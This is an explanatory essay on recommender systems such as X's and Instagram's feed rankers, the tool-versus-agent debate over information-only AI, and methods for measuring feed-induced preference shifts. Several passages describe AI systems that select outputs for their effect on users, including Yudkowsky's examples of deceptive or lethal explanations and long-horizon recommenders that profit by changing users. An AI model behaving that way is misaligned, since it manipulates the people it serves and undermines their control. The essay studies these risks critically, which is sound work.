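# Recommender systems as information-only systems that change their users

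## What does a recommender system do to produce a feed?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for a particular user. Recommenders fill the home pages of YouTube, Netflix and Amazon and the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter). Companies use them because nobody could look through every item, and because a well-chosen selection keeps people coming back.

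A recommender is an information-only system, meaning that it only displays its outputs to people. Users take every further step themselves, such as clicking, buying or voting. Some people who think about AI risk have argued that an AI of this kind would have no influence of its own. Recommenders offer a way to test that argument, since billions of people already use them. If they change what their users believe, want or do, the argument needs at least some revision.

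### From opening the app to a set of predictions

X and Meta have both published enough about their rankers for an outsider to follow a single request. When a user opens X, they land on "For You", the default feed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) uses the code that X released in 2025 to trace how this feed is built, working backwards from the finished timeline.

The server first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Roughly half come from accounts the user follows, according to *the algorithm*, X's description of that code. The rest come from strangers, and about 35 separate sources find them by modelling the user's interests and past interactions. Fixed rules then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. Other services attach information to each remaining post, such as whether the author pays for a blue checkmark and how closely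 the post matches the user's interests.

Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely this user is to respond to each remaining candidate in each of 15 ways, including liking, replying and reposting. Recorded activity like this, together with time spent, is called engagement. The model does not estimate whether a post is true, well written or good for the reader, except to the extent that those qualities affect what people click.

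X has since rebuilt the predictor, though the sequence of steps is much the same. In January 2026 X described a new ranking model adapted from Grok-1, a language model by its sister company xAI, and in August it released much more code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August release, counts about sixty predictions per post, including whether the user will mute, block or report the author and how many seconds they will spend looking at the post.

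Instagram's feed works similarly. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta, describes several rounds of scoring, the last of which handles a few hundred candidates per request.

### The score

The system now has a row of probabilities for each post and needs a single number to sort by. Both companies use a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

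Each p is the predicted probability of one response, and each w is a weight, or how much the company has decided that response is worth. The following example has two posts and two responses.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with weights 1 and 10 | Score with weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

If a reply is worth ten likes, post A scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20 and post B scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.54, so B ranks first. If a reply is worth the same as a like, A ranks first, with 0.11 to B's 0.09. B overtakes A when a reply is worth more than 1.5 likes. The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in both cases, and the predictions could be perfectly accurate.

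Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish between estimating the probabilities, which is forecasting, and setting the weights, which is a judgment made by the platform. In 2023 X published weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026 it cut the reply weight to 5.0, which gives the ten-to-one ratio in the example. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), dated the publication of the working weights to 13 August. The Knight First Amendment Institute, commenting on the 2023 code, warned that platforms adjust such numbers frequently, and Facebook made a much-discussed change of this kind in 2018.

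The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions. As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, one report does not cancel out 468 likes, a claim that spread after the August release because the weight on a report is −234 and the weight on a like is 0.5. The formula uses the probability that this viewer will report this post, which is usually so small that it needs a large weight to matter.

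Changing the weights can also leave a feed's order largely the same. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranker and ran it on posts from the 2024 US election. When they swapped in the August 2026 weights, the new order had a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old one (1 would mean an identical order). Of the 2,083 weightings they tried, 1,489 gave a correlation of 0.95 or higher, presumably because posts that attract one kind of response tend to attract the others too. This was a simulation, however, and the top few posts can change even when the correlation over thousands of posts is high.

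Chen and colleagues report that Instagram chooses the weights with an automated search, which tests them on live traffic and keeps those that do best on a few company-wide metrics. They credit the kind of changes their paper describes with increasing sessions and daily active users on Meta's other surfaces. Because the score formula is not a learned function, engineers can add a term through a configuration change, release it within hours and remove it just as fast.

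Some people like nearly everything they see. On Instagram, the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's past rate of liking, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habit rather than the post. Meta's engineers therefore chose to keep the prediction p in the score and add a second term, with its own weight, that rewards a post for beating a baseline b, for example max(0, p − b). If b is the viewer's past rate of liking and p is 0.32, the second term before weighting is 0.02 for a viewer who likes 30% of posts and 0.30 for a viewer who likes 2%.

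The ranking objective is the quantity that a recommender is trained or tuned to maximize. In these systems it has two layers. The software sorts the items for each request by the weighted sum, and the company tunes the weights to raise its own metrics over days or weeks.

### Ordering and display

After scoring posts, a recommender system may adjust their ranking. In the August 2026 version of X, the second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%, so that one prolific account cannot fill the feed. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. Another step replaces posts that are too similar to each other. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code also multiplied the scores of posts by authors with a paid checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies that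 boost. It uses payment status as one of the inputs to the predictor, and outsiders cannot determine the effect from the code.

X then selects 50 posts, runs visibility checks that remove some of them, inserts advertisements and shows about 35. The posts a user sees are that user's exposure, which is distinct from what the user does or thinks afterwards. The system chose these posts from a few thousand candidates, so it also excluded well over 90% of the candidates from this visit. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without prediction or scoring.

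Outsiders cannot verify all of this. In the 2025 release, all 30 ranking weights were set to zero because X set the real values elsewhere. The August 2026 release included the real values, but Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict rule-breaking. People outside the company also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

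### Logging, retraining and reinforcement learning

The user scrolls, stops at one post, likes another and closes the app. The company logs each event with the post and its position in the feed. On X, the user's recent activity helps determine which candidate posts the next request retrieves, though a refresh within three minutes may reuse the old pool. At longer intervals, engineers retrain the prediction models on the logs of all users.

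This creates a feedback loop, because the model learns from responses to posts that an earlier version of the model selected, and it gets no information about how the user would have responded to the rest. People also click on the top item partly because it is at the top, which distorts the record further. Engineers try to correct for this. Chen and colleagues mention a YouTube ranker that learns the effect of position as a separate component during training, then drops that component when ranking videos for users.

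The prediction step described so far estimates only the user's response to the current post. A recommender that picks each item only for its immediate expected reward is called myopic. Recommenders that also consider later rewards usually involve reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and reward. The software observes a situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and observes the new situation that results. Over many rounds, it adjusts how it chooses actions to increase the total reward.

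Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, spell out how this maps onto a feed. The situation, or state, is a record of how the user has responded to recent recommendations. The action is the next item or batch of items. The reward is usually a click or a like. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state after a given action, and a discount factor, written γ, sets how much later rewards count. The quantity to maximize is

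r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward from the current recommendation, r₁ the reward from the next one, and so on. With γ = 0 only the current click matters and the recommender is myopic. With γ = 0.99, a click fifty recommendations from now still counts for about 0.6 of a click today. A recommender trained in this second way is a long-horizon recommender. It can gain by showing something that earns little now if that leads to a state in which the user clicks more later, and one way to reach such a state is for the user to change. Some large platforms have begun to train recommenders like this.

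The two types are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. A ranker like Instagram's scores each post by the immediate responses it is expected to draw, but the company tunes the weights using metrics such as how often people return. Later behaviour can therefore influence the ranking through the tuning, even when no part of the ranking software predicts it.

### In what sense the system only informs

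Throughout these steps, the recommender can affect the user only through what it displays. It is information-only in the sense that it cannot press the like button, buy the product or hold an opinion on anyone's behalf, and the user can put the phone down. The information channel is the means by which the recommender's output reaches people (what appears, in what order and how often). This channel exists whatever the ranking objective is, even if the feed is random.

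Three common features are borderline cases under the definition. Autoplay starts the next video unless the user stops it, so the user no longer has to choose to watch it. Notifications reach people who have not opened the app. On X, recommended notifications are a separate recommender product, and the 2025 code covers them along with the For You feed. Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the bottom of the screen, so there is no end of a page where the user would have to ask for more.

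All three only display things, and a user can refuse each of them, so it seems reasonable to count them as part of the information channel. But they change what happens when the user does nothing. A system with autoplay and notifications differs from an adviser who speaks only when asked, and an effect that depends on those features would be weaker evidence about a plain ranked list.

### How experiments measure an effect

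People who use a feed heavily differ from people who don't in many ways besides the feed, so comparing the two groups is a poor way to measure the feed's effects. Random assignment addresses this by letting chance decide who gets which feed, so the groups differ only by luck and by the feed itself. In a holdout experiment, the company or researcher randomly assigns some users to go without the system altogether.

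In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to re-rank the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of randomly chosen participants, while a control group kept the platforms' own ranking. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, they analysed the 9,386 who completed at least one survey and kept it running for a week or more. This is narrower than an intention-to-treat estimate, which compares everyone assigned to each group, including those who dropped out or ignored the treatment, because people who stick with a treatment may be unusual. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropping out differed between the groups, which makes the narrower sample less worrying, but their result describes people willing to keep the software.

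The re-ranked feeds reduced affective polarization, the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other, by about 0.03 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people in the sample are spread on an outcome. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of this size would take a person from the middle of the distribution to being less polarized than about 51% of the sample. That is a very small change for an individual, though it could still matter across a whole electorate.

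A confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If an experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. In Li and Gao's study of election posts, for instance, posts linking to low-credibility sources received on average 0.334 times as many views as posts linking to high-credibility ones, with a 95% interval from 0.223 to 0.508. When an interval for an effect includes zero, the experiment has not shown that there is an effect, and it has shown that there is none only if the interval is narrow enough to exclude every effect large enough to matter.

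## Who holds that an AI which only gives information is inert, and what do they claim?

Much of the argument about information-only AI starts from a distinction between tools and agents, which Holden Karnofsky (2012) drew in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. People at the institute expected a very capable AI to have a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, and to reshape the world to maximize it. They hoped to work out in advance how to make that function match human values. Karnofsky thought this plan had a more than 90% chance of going catastrophically wrong, even if 100 outstanding experts had checked the design. He also thought the institute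 had neglected the safer option of building an AI that doesn't act.

### Tools and agents

His example was Google Maps. As he understood it, the program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, ask for another route or ignore the suggestion. He wrote that the program has "no reason to try to 'trick' me".

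Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions scored well. An agent carries out A. If programmers can separate the calculation from the next step, they can always choose the summary. Karnofsky believed this separation was possible in nearly all existing software, and he listed Google Search, Siri, the quiz-playing system Watson and the chess program Rybka. He accepted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. He also treated D as fixed. A tool that needed more data would display a suggestion to collect it.

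A year earlier he had sketched such a program in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The software builds a scoring function from the user's request, predicts the outcome of each possible action and reports the one with the highest score. A programmer would only need to change the last line to turn this into an agent.

### The inertness argument

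It is tempting to conclude that a system of this kind has no influence of its own. Put as numbered steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. The system can only display information, so it has no means of acting on the world.
2. A person looks at each output and decides whether to do anything about it.
3. Whatever follows from a person's decision is that person's doing.
4. So the effects of the system's outputs are the person's doing, and the system itself is inert.

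"Inert" could mean at least three things here:

- **The effect claim:** an information-only system changes nothing of importance in people.
- **The aim claim:** nothing selects the system's outputs for their effects on the person who reads them.
- **The control claim:** the person can ignore the output, switch the system off and undo its effects.

One of these claims can be true of a system when another is false. A hurricane forecast satisfies the aim claim, because the model behind it estimates wind and rain rather than readers' reactions, but it can lead a whole town to evacuate. An advertisement that nobody notices fails the aim claim, because the advertiser chose it for its effect, even though it had none. Someone who reads the ending of a detective novel in a review could have stopped reading, but can't undo it afterwards.

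Karnofsky did not hold the effect claim. In the emails he agreed that his imagined program would be "enormously dangerous", since anyone who had it could use it to pursue their own goals, and he worried about a person using it to take control of the world. His argument depended on the aim claim, because he trusted the display on the grounds that nothing in the program rewards misleading the reader. He also relied on part of the control claim, because a user has to be able to notice and reject a bad answer. Evidence that information changes people would refute the effect claim but leave most of Karnofsky's argument intact.

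### Yudkowsky on what it takes to explain a plan

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, disputed the claim about aims. He argued that reporting the best action is not a trivial step. A map is enough to show a driving route. But if you ask Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, why it recommends moving a pawn, the complete answer is a search tree containing billions of possible sequences of moves. If an AI outputs a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may have no way to check for themselves that the protein folds as predicted.

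So the software has to select an explanation that a person can follow, and it needs a criterion for doing so. Yudkowsky considered some possible criteria. If the software selects the explanation that leads to the best outcome, it may select a false statement that gets the user to do the right thing. If it selects the one that makes the user happiest, it may persuade the user to take drugs.

Rewarding accurate predictions doesn't fix this either. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system displays a report that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient believes it and commits suicide. The death gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct.

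In all of these cases the program only displays text, as Karnofsky wanted, but it selects the text based on its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky concluded that an instruction to only make suggestions is "just more English" until somebody writes the criterion as mathematics.

The prediction step is similarly ambiguous. A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 discussion thread, asked whether the software is supposed to predict what happens if people carry out the plan or what happens if the computer outputs it. The first prediction can ignore how the plan is presented, but the second has to include how people will react to it. Software that uses the second kind of prediction to pick the highest-scoring output is therefore picking a reaction.

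Yudkowsky seems to have shown that a display step can contain an aim, but not that it must. He said that no particular failure was certain. A designer can avoid the problem in Google Maps by drawing every route the same way, whatever the driver is likely to do next. This gets harder as answers become longer and more difficult to check. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had made little progress on saying precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, so his reply leaves the control claim largely open.

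### Gwern on whether tools stay tools

The writer Gwern Branwen made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He expects people to replace a tool with an agent even if the tool would be safer, and he gives an economic reason and a technical one.

The economic reason is that people are slow. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, even infinitely fast software would only double the overall speed. People also get worse at checking. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions, and by around 2007, on Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games.

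The technical reason is that software learns better when it can choose what to learn from. An agent can decide which data to collect, how long to spend on a calculation and which experiment to try next, while Karnofsky's tool has to work with the data it is given. Gwern added a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool, because it can always choose only to communicate, and that it does better wherever acting helps. He noted that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help.

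One of Gwern's examples of an agent replacing a tool is YouTube's switch from predicting the next video to using REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The recommender still only displayed videos, but YouTube now trained it on the results of its own recommendations. So an information-only system can still be an agent in Gwern's sense.

His forecast has held up fairly well, since by 2025 the leading AI companies were concentrating on agents. But he was forecasting what people would build, which leaves open whether a tool that remains a tool has any influence.

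Gwern's remarks on Google Maps and Waze bear on that more directly. People ask for directions to follow them, so an app with millions of users changes the traffic. It can make the traffic worse, since routes that are each fastest for one driver may together slow everybody down, and he reported that people regularly accuse these apps of doing so in Los Angeles. Gwern thus rejects the effect claim, and his examples of people losing the ability to check a computer's advice count against the control claim. The traffic example doesn't count against the aim claim, because an app can jam a road even if nobody selected its directions to do that.

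### Scientist AI

A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has made the most developed recent proposal for an AI that informs without acting. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It consists of a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Given a question and a possible answer, the inference machine outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

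Bengio and colleagues think an AI needs intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to it) and goal-directedness to pose the dangers they worry about. A person with locked-in syndrome can be very intelligent but have no affordances. They define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome in the world to another. By this definition, a classifier that simply fits probabilities to data is not goal-directed, but one that artificially counts one category double is. Scientist AI would be intelligent, with very limited affordances and no goals.

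They explicitly reject the claim that an AI which only gives information has no effect on the world. Its answers affect the world by informing what users do. If such a system were trained to be accurate over the long run, it could improve its accuracy by making the world easier to predict. Even without that incentive, a forecast can change what it predicts, as when an election forecast influences the result.

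A small calculation shows why accuracy alone doesn't settle what the system should output. Let p be the published probability that a bank will fail, and let f(p) be the actual probability once depositors have read the forecast. The forecast is accurate when

p = f(p)

Suppose a forecast that a bank has a 2% chance of failing keeps depositors calm, so the chance stays at 2%, while a forecast of 95% starts a run that raises the chance to 95%. Both forecasts are accurate, so the choice between them has to rest on something other than accuracy, and that choice may determine whether the bank survives.

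To remedy this, Bengio and colleagues would train the system on an objective that doesn't depend on the effects of its answers, and give it no memory between questions. They would also ask it for probabilities in an imagined world where its output has no influence, for example because somebody deletes it immediately. In the bank example, this leaves the system no choice between forecasts, because the bank has only one probability of failure if nobody reads the forecast.

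But people do then read the answer, which can still influence them and can turn out to be wrong because they read it. The remedy therefore supports the claim about the system's aims but not the claim about its effects. The group would add a second copy of the system to estimate whether releasing an answer would cause harm, and to withhold it if so, which suggests that they don't want to rely only on the reader's judgment. They also warn that people could use Scientist AI to write propaganda, or could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then doing it. Tallinn had raised much the same possibility in 2011.

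All of this is a research plan. The group says that researchers have so far tried the inference methods only on short theories in narrow domains, and that more work is needed to find out whether agency could emerge anyway.

### Google Maps and a video feed

Karnofsky's list of tools doesn't include a recommender, and a video feed fits his definition much less well than Google Maps does.

In Google Maps, action A is driving a particular route, and the score estimates how long the drive would take. Displaying the route is different from driving it. In a video feed, the software scores the action of showing a particular video to a particular viewer, so displaying the video carries out the action. Karnofsky's safeguard of reporting the best action instead of executing it is therefore not available. By his definition, the feed looks like an agent whose only possible action is to show people things.

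The claim that an information-only AI has no aim for what its user does holds for Google Maps as Karnofsky describes it, because a route's score doesn't depend on whether the driver is likely to take it. The claim fails for a feed ranked by predicted engagement, at least for the viewer's immediate responses. A model that predicts likes and replies has no goal in Bengio and colleagues' sense, but a company that counts a reply as worth ten likes adds a preference about what the viewer does. That preference doesn't imply that the feed selects videos to cause lasting changes in the viewer's opinions or tastes. A myopic recommender, which is trained only on immediate responses, isn't rewarded for such changes, although the computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned, using social media as his example, that recommenders may pursue them anyway.

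The claim that an AI which only gives information has no effect is already doubtful for Google Maps, since the app changes where people drive. Experiments are needed to find out whether a feed changes anything important in its viewers.

The claim that users are in control fits Google Maps better than a video recommender, although anybody can close either app. A driver types in a destination and can tell whether the route led there. A viewer usually doesn't state a goal, and can't see the videos that the system passed over. Even with Google Maps, control is limited, because people who never open the app can still sit in the traffic that its users create.

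The two differences are whose goal sets the ranking and whether the system is scored on the user's response. One can occur without the other, as simple examples show.

| | Not scored on the user's response | Scored on the user's response |
|---|---|---|
| **The user sets the goal** | A map app that finds the fastest route to a chosen address | A language app that picks the exercises expected to raise the learner's test score |
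| **The company sets the goal** | A shop that always lists its own brand first | A video feed ranked by predicted watch time |

The aim claim fails for both systems in the right-hand column. The language app selects exercises for their effect on the learner, but the learner asked for that change and would be disappointed without it, whereas the viewer of the video feed didn't ask to be changed. A system can also move from one cell to another without any visible change. For example, the aim claim would no longer hold for a map app if the company began choosing which routes to display by how often drivers come back to the app.

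## When has a recommender changed what a person wants?

Testing the effect claim means finding out whether a feed has changed anything important in its users. Platforms mostly record activity, which can change while a person's wants stay the same. So it helps to separate the things a feed might change before looking for evidence that it has changed them.

### Five kinds of change

Suppose a music app starts recommending jazz to someone who has mostly listened to pop. At least five things could change.

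| What changes | The jazz example | Good evidence | A common measure that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The app shows the listener more jazz | Records of everything the app displayed, compared across randomly assigned feeds | Play counts, which leave out whatever the listener scrolled past |
| Behaviour | The listener plays more jazz | Plays inside and outside the app, compared across randomly assigned groups | Plays before and after for one group, which also reflect friends, seasons and fashion |
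| Belief | The listener now thinks that most jazz is improvised | Answers to factual questions in each group | Shares, since people pass on things they don't believe |
| Attitude | The listener now thinks that schools should teach jazz | Survey answers in each group, ideally repeated later | Follows, since people follow accounts they dislike |
| Taste or preference | The listener wants to hear jazz when other music is just as easy to play | Choices that each group makes from an identical menu | The share of clicks that go to jazz, which can rise only because the app showed more of it |

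An attitude is a judgment for or against something, while a taste concerns what people want for themselves. A person can admire opera without ever wanting to see one. Affective polarization, which Stray and colleagues measured in their re-ranking experiment, is an attitude.

### Compared with what?

People's tastes can change without a recommender. A listener might come to jazz through a friend or grow bored with pop. An induced preference shift is therefore a change in what a user wants that would not have occurred under a stated alternative, such as a random or chronological feed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that anyone who says an AI system influenced a person has to say what they are comparing the system with. They compare it with a system that does nothing, and count the person as influenced if their preferences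 would probably have developed differently without the system's actions.

The choice of alternative can change the answer completely. Suppose the listener's liking for jazz goes from 3 to 6 on a ten-point scale during a year with the app's ranked feed. Here are some made-up figures for how the same listener would have ended the same year otherwise:

| Alternative | Liking for jazz after a year | Shift induced by the ranked feed |
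|---|---|---|
| No feed | 4 | +2 |
| Random feed | 7 | −1 |
| Chronological feed | 5 | +1 |

The ranked feed increased the listener's liking for jazz compared with no feed but reduced it compared with a random feed. The before-and-after change, +3, differs from both of these effects.

Each alternative has drawbacks. Taking the feed away also takes away hours of listening, and the listener may fill them with radio, which can change tastes too. A random feed keeps the hours and removes only the selection. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use a random feed as a stand-in for having no recommender, and call the changes under it natural preference shifts. They would have preferred to compare with a user who could look through all existing content, but nobody can collect data on such a user. A random feed also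 isn't neutral. If 70% of the songs in the catalogue are pop, about 70% of the feed will be too. A chronological feed depends on which accounts the user follows, and an earlier recommender may have suggested many of those.

Researchers can't observe the same listener over the same period both with and without a recommender, so experiments compare the averages of randomly assigned groups. Those averages can hide changes in individuals. If a feed moves half its users two points towards jazz and the other half two points away, the average shift is zero even though every user changed.

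### From clicks to wants

An app can record what it displayed and what the user picked, but not what the user wanted. Researchers have to infer preferences from choices using a choice model, which is an assumption about how people choose.

Carroll and colleagues use a standard one called the conditional logit. In a simple version, the probability that a user picks genre g from a list is proportional to

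s × e^(βu)

where s is the share of the list that belongs to that genre, u is how much the user values the genre, and β is how closely the user's choices follow those values. With β = 0 the user picks at random.

If a listener values jazz and pop equally, the exponential terms cancel, and jazz's share of the listener's picks equals its share of the list. When the app raises jazz from 20% to 60% of the list, jazz rises from 20% to 60% of the picks without any change in the listener's taste.

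Researchers can correct for this if they know what the app displayed. A harder problem remains even when the list stays the same. Suppose the list is always half jazz and half pop, and the listener goes from picking jazz 73% of the time to 88%. If β is 1 throughout, the listener now values jazz over pop by 2 units instead of 1. But the picks would be the same if the gap in value had stayed at 1 and β had doubled, meaning the listener had become more consistent in choosing what they already liked.

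We can't tell from the logs which of these happened. Carroll and colleagues therefore assume they know the choice model, and argue that inferring preferences seems too difficult without this or some other assumption. When they gave their method a somewhat inaccurate choice model, it still estimated preferences nearly as well as a method given the exact model of how preferences evolved. This is encouraging, but the users were simulated, and real people may depart from the choice model in ways the researchers didn't test.

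### Choosing things one doesn't want

The conditional logit treats any gap between what people choose and what they value as random noise, but the gap can be systematic. *How are preferences revealed* distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's actions, from normative preferences, the person's actual interests. It lists five conditions that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices between the present and the future. A video feed with autoplay and advertisements seems to meet several.

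Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the problem to hosting a party. A guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who judges by what guests eat will refill the bowl either way.

In their model of a feed, the user has an impulsive side and a considered side. Each item appeals to the impulsive side with probability p, and when it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the considered side decides. After each item, the considered side still wants more with probability q. While it does, an item is worth v on average, and afterwards items are worth nothing. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. For a user who decides to open the app, the averages per session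 are:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here the user views 1/(1 − q) items that they want, then p/(1 − p) more on impulse. Suppose v = 2 and W = 1. A user with q = 0.9 and p = 0 views ten items, wants all ten, and gets a net value of 10. A user with q = 5/6 and p = 0.8 also views ten items but wants only six, so the net value is 6 − 4 = 2. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these two users apart.

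If the platform keeps q at 5/6 and looks for content with a higher p, sessions get longer until p reaches 6/7, where the user views twelve items and gains nothing overall. Beyond that point, the user's considered side sees that visits aren't worthwhile and the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They assume that the platform is trying to make its users happy, so the failure comes from treating behaviour as a record of what people want.

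In this model, the user scrolls more because the content has changed, not because their preferences have. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that models of addiction go further by having past consumption change what a person values later. Their own model is theoretical, and it treats the wishes of the user's considered side as the user's actual preferences. Someone who enjoys spending an evening online might reasonably dispute that assumption.

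### Liking what one chose

So far we have assumed that people have definite wants, even if their choices are a poor guide to them. Ariely and Norton (2008), in *How actions create*, doubt that people usually have such wants. They argue that people often construct a preference while choosing, under the influence of irrelevant circumstances, and later treat the choice as evidence of a stable taste. In one experiment they describe, participants said whether they would buy a bottle of wine at a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number. Those given higher prices then bid more for wine in an auction. If tastes form this way, a recommender might create a taste just by affecting which song somebody plays first.

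Psychologists have usually tested whether choosing changes preferences by asking people to rate some items, choose between two they rated equally, and rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's to fall. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that this can happen even if preferences stay the same. Ratings are imprecise, so a person may give two albums a 7 while slightly preferring one of them. They are more likely to choose that album and also likely to rate it higher the next time. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated participants whose preferences never changed and found the same pattern. Comparing music app users' ratings of jazz before and after they chose a jazz album would have the same flaw.

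Later experiments corrected for this. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 of them, with 2,191 participants in total, and still found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.32 to 0.49).

However, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, found no effect of choice on preferences when participants chose between lotteries for real money. They randomly paired a lottery with one that was obviously better or obviously worse, so that chance determined whether participants chose it. Participants then chose between that lottery and a new one. Those who had chosen the original lottery earlier picked it about as often as those who had rejected it.

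People have less room to construct a preference for a lottery, which has stated odds and prizes, than for a song. The 43 studies are therefore probably a better guide to music. But Alós-Ferrer and Granic also question whether ratings of this kind predict what people will choose, and a recommender's effect on choices matters most here.

The definition of an induced preference shift applies even if people have no settled taste for jazz before they hear it. The definition compares what a listener wants after one feed with what the same listener would have wanted after another, and neither preference has to be the listener's true one.

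### Four cases

A listener discovers jazz through an app and is glad of it. Compared with having no feed, this is probably an induced preference shift, though a random feed might have produced the same shift. The listener may also have been someone who would always have enjoyed jazz but had never heard any. Researchers could test this by playing jazz to similar people who are new to it. If they like it on first hearing as much as the app's regular users do, the app helped people find a taste they more or less had already. If liking grows over months of listening, the app helped to create the taste.

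A voter's feed accurately reports that a candidate voted to close the local hospital, and she switches to the opponent. Her preference between the candidates changed, but she wanted a hospital nearby all along. Whether this is a preference shift depends on which of these wants the definition covers. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 framework doesn't separate them, because it combines preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state". It seems clearer to call this a change of belief that changed her behaviour. It still counts against the effect claim, since votes matter whatever the reason for them.

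A third user keeps scrolling and regrets it. The feed has changed this person's behaviour, but the regret suggests that what they want on reflection is the same as before. We would have more reason to suspect a change in taste if the user came to find evenings without the app dull, while people who had never had the feed did not find such evenings dull.

The last user now follows several activist accounts, as happened in an experiment on X. This change in behaviour doesn't require a change in attitude, since journalists follow plenty of people they disagree with. But it also changes what the user sees later, even in a chronological feed. Switching off the ranking won't undo this, and the user's attitudes may shift months later because of posts that no ranking algorithm selected. A fair comparison needs people who had the chronological feed before any of the new follows.

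### Welcome change and manipulation

The definition applies whether the change is good or bad, so it covers both the new jazz fan and somebody whom a feed has turned into a conspiracy theorist.

When a person approves of a change in what they want, that approval is weak evidence that the influence was acceptable if the influence also produced the approval. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them to him anyway, he becomes a believer and wants to see more. A person's earlier preferences can also be a poor guide. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it.

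A stricter test would allow a system to influence someone only if every self the person might become would rate the outcome at least as highly as doing nothing. The jazz listener's case may well pass this test, but Bob's fails. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards, including this one, and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. They also showed that changing the story in Bob's case, while keeping the same numbers, can make the influence seem desirable. So a person's preferences before and after the change can't be all that matters, and the method of influence seems to matter too.

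Philosophers who study manipulation mostly look at methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics such as nagging, peer pressure, heightening a fear, and making people doubt their own judgment so that they rely on yours. Philosophers agree less on what makes all of these manipulative. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account is that manipulation is trickery, meaning an attempt to get people to violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. One example is trying to make somebody more afraid than you think the danger warrants.

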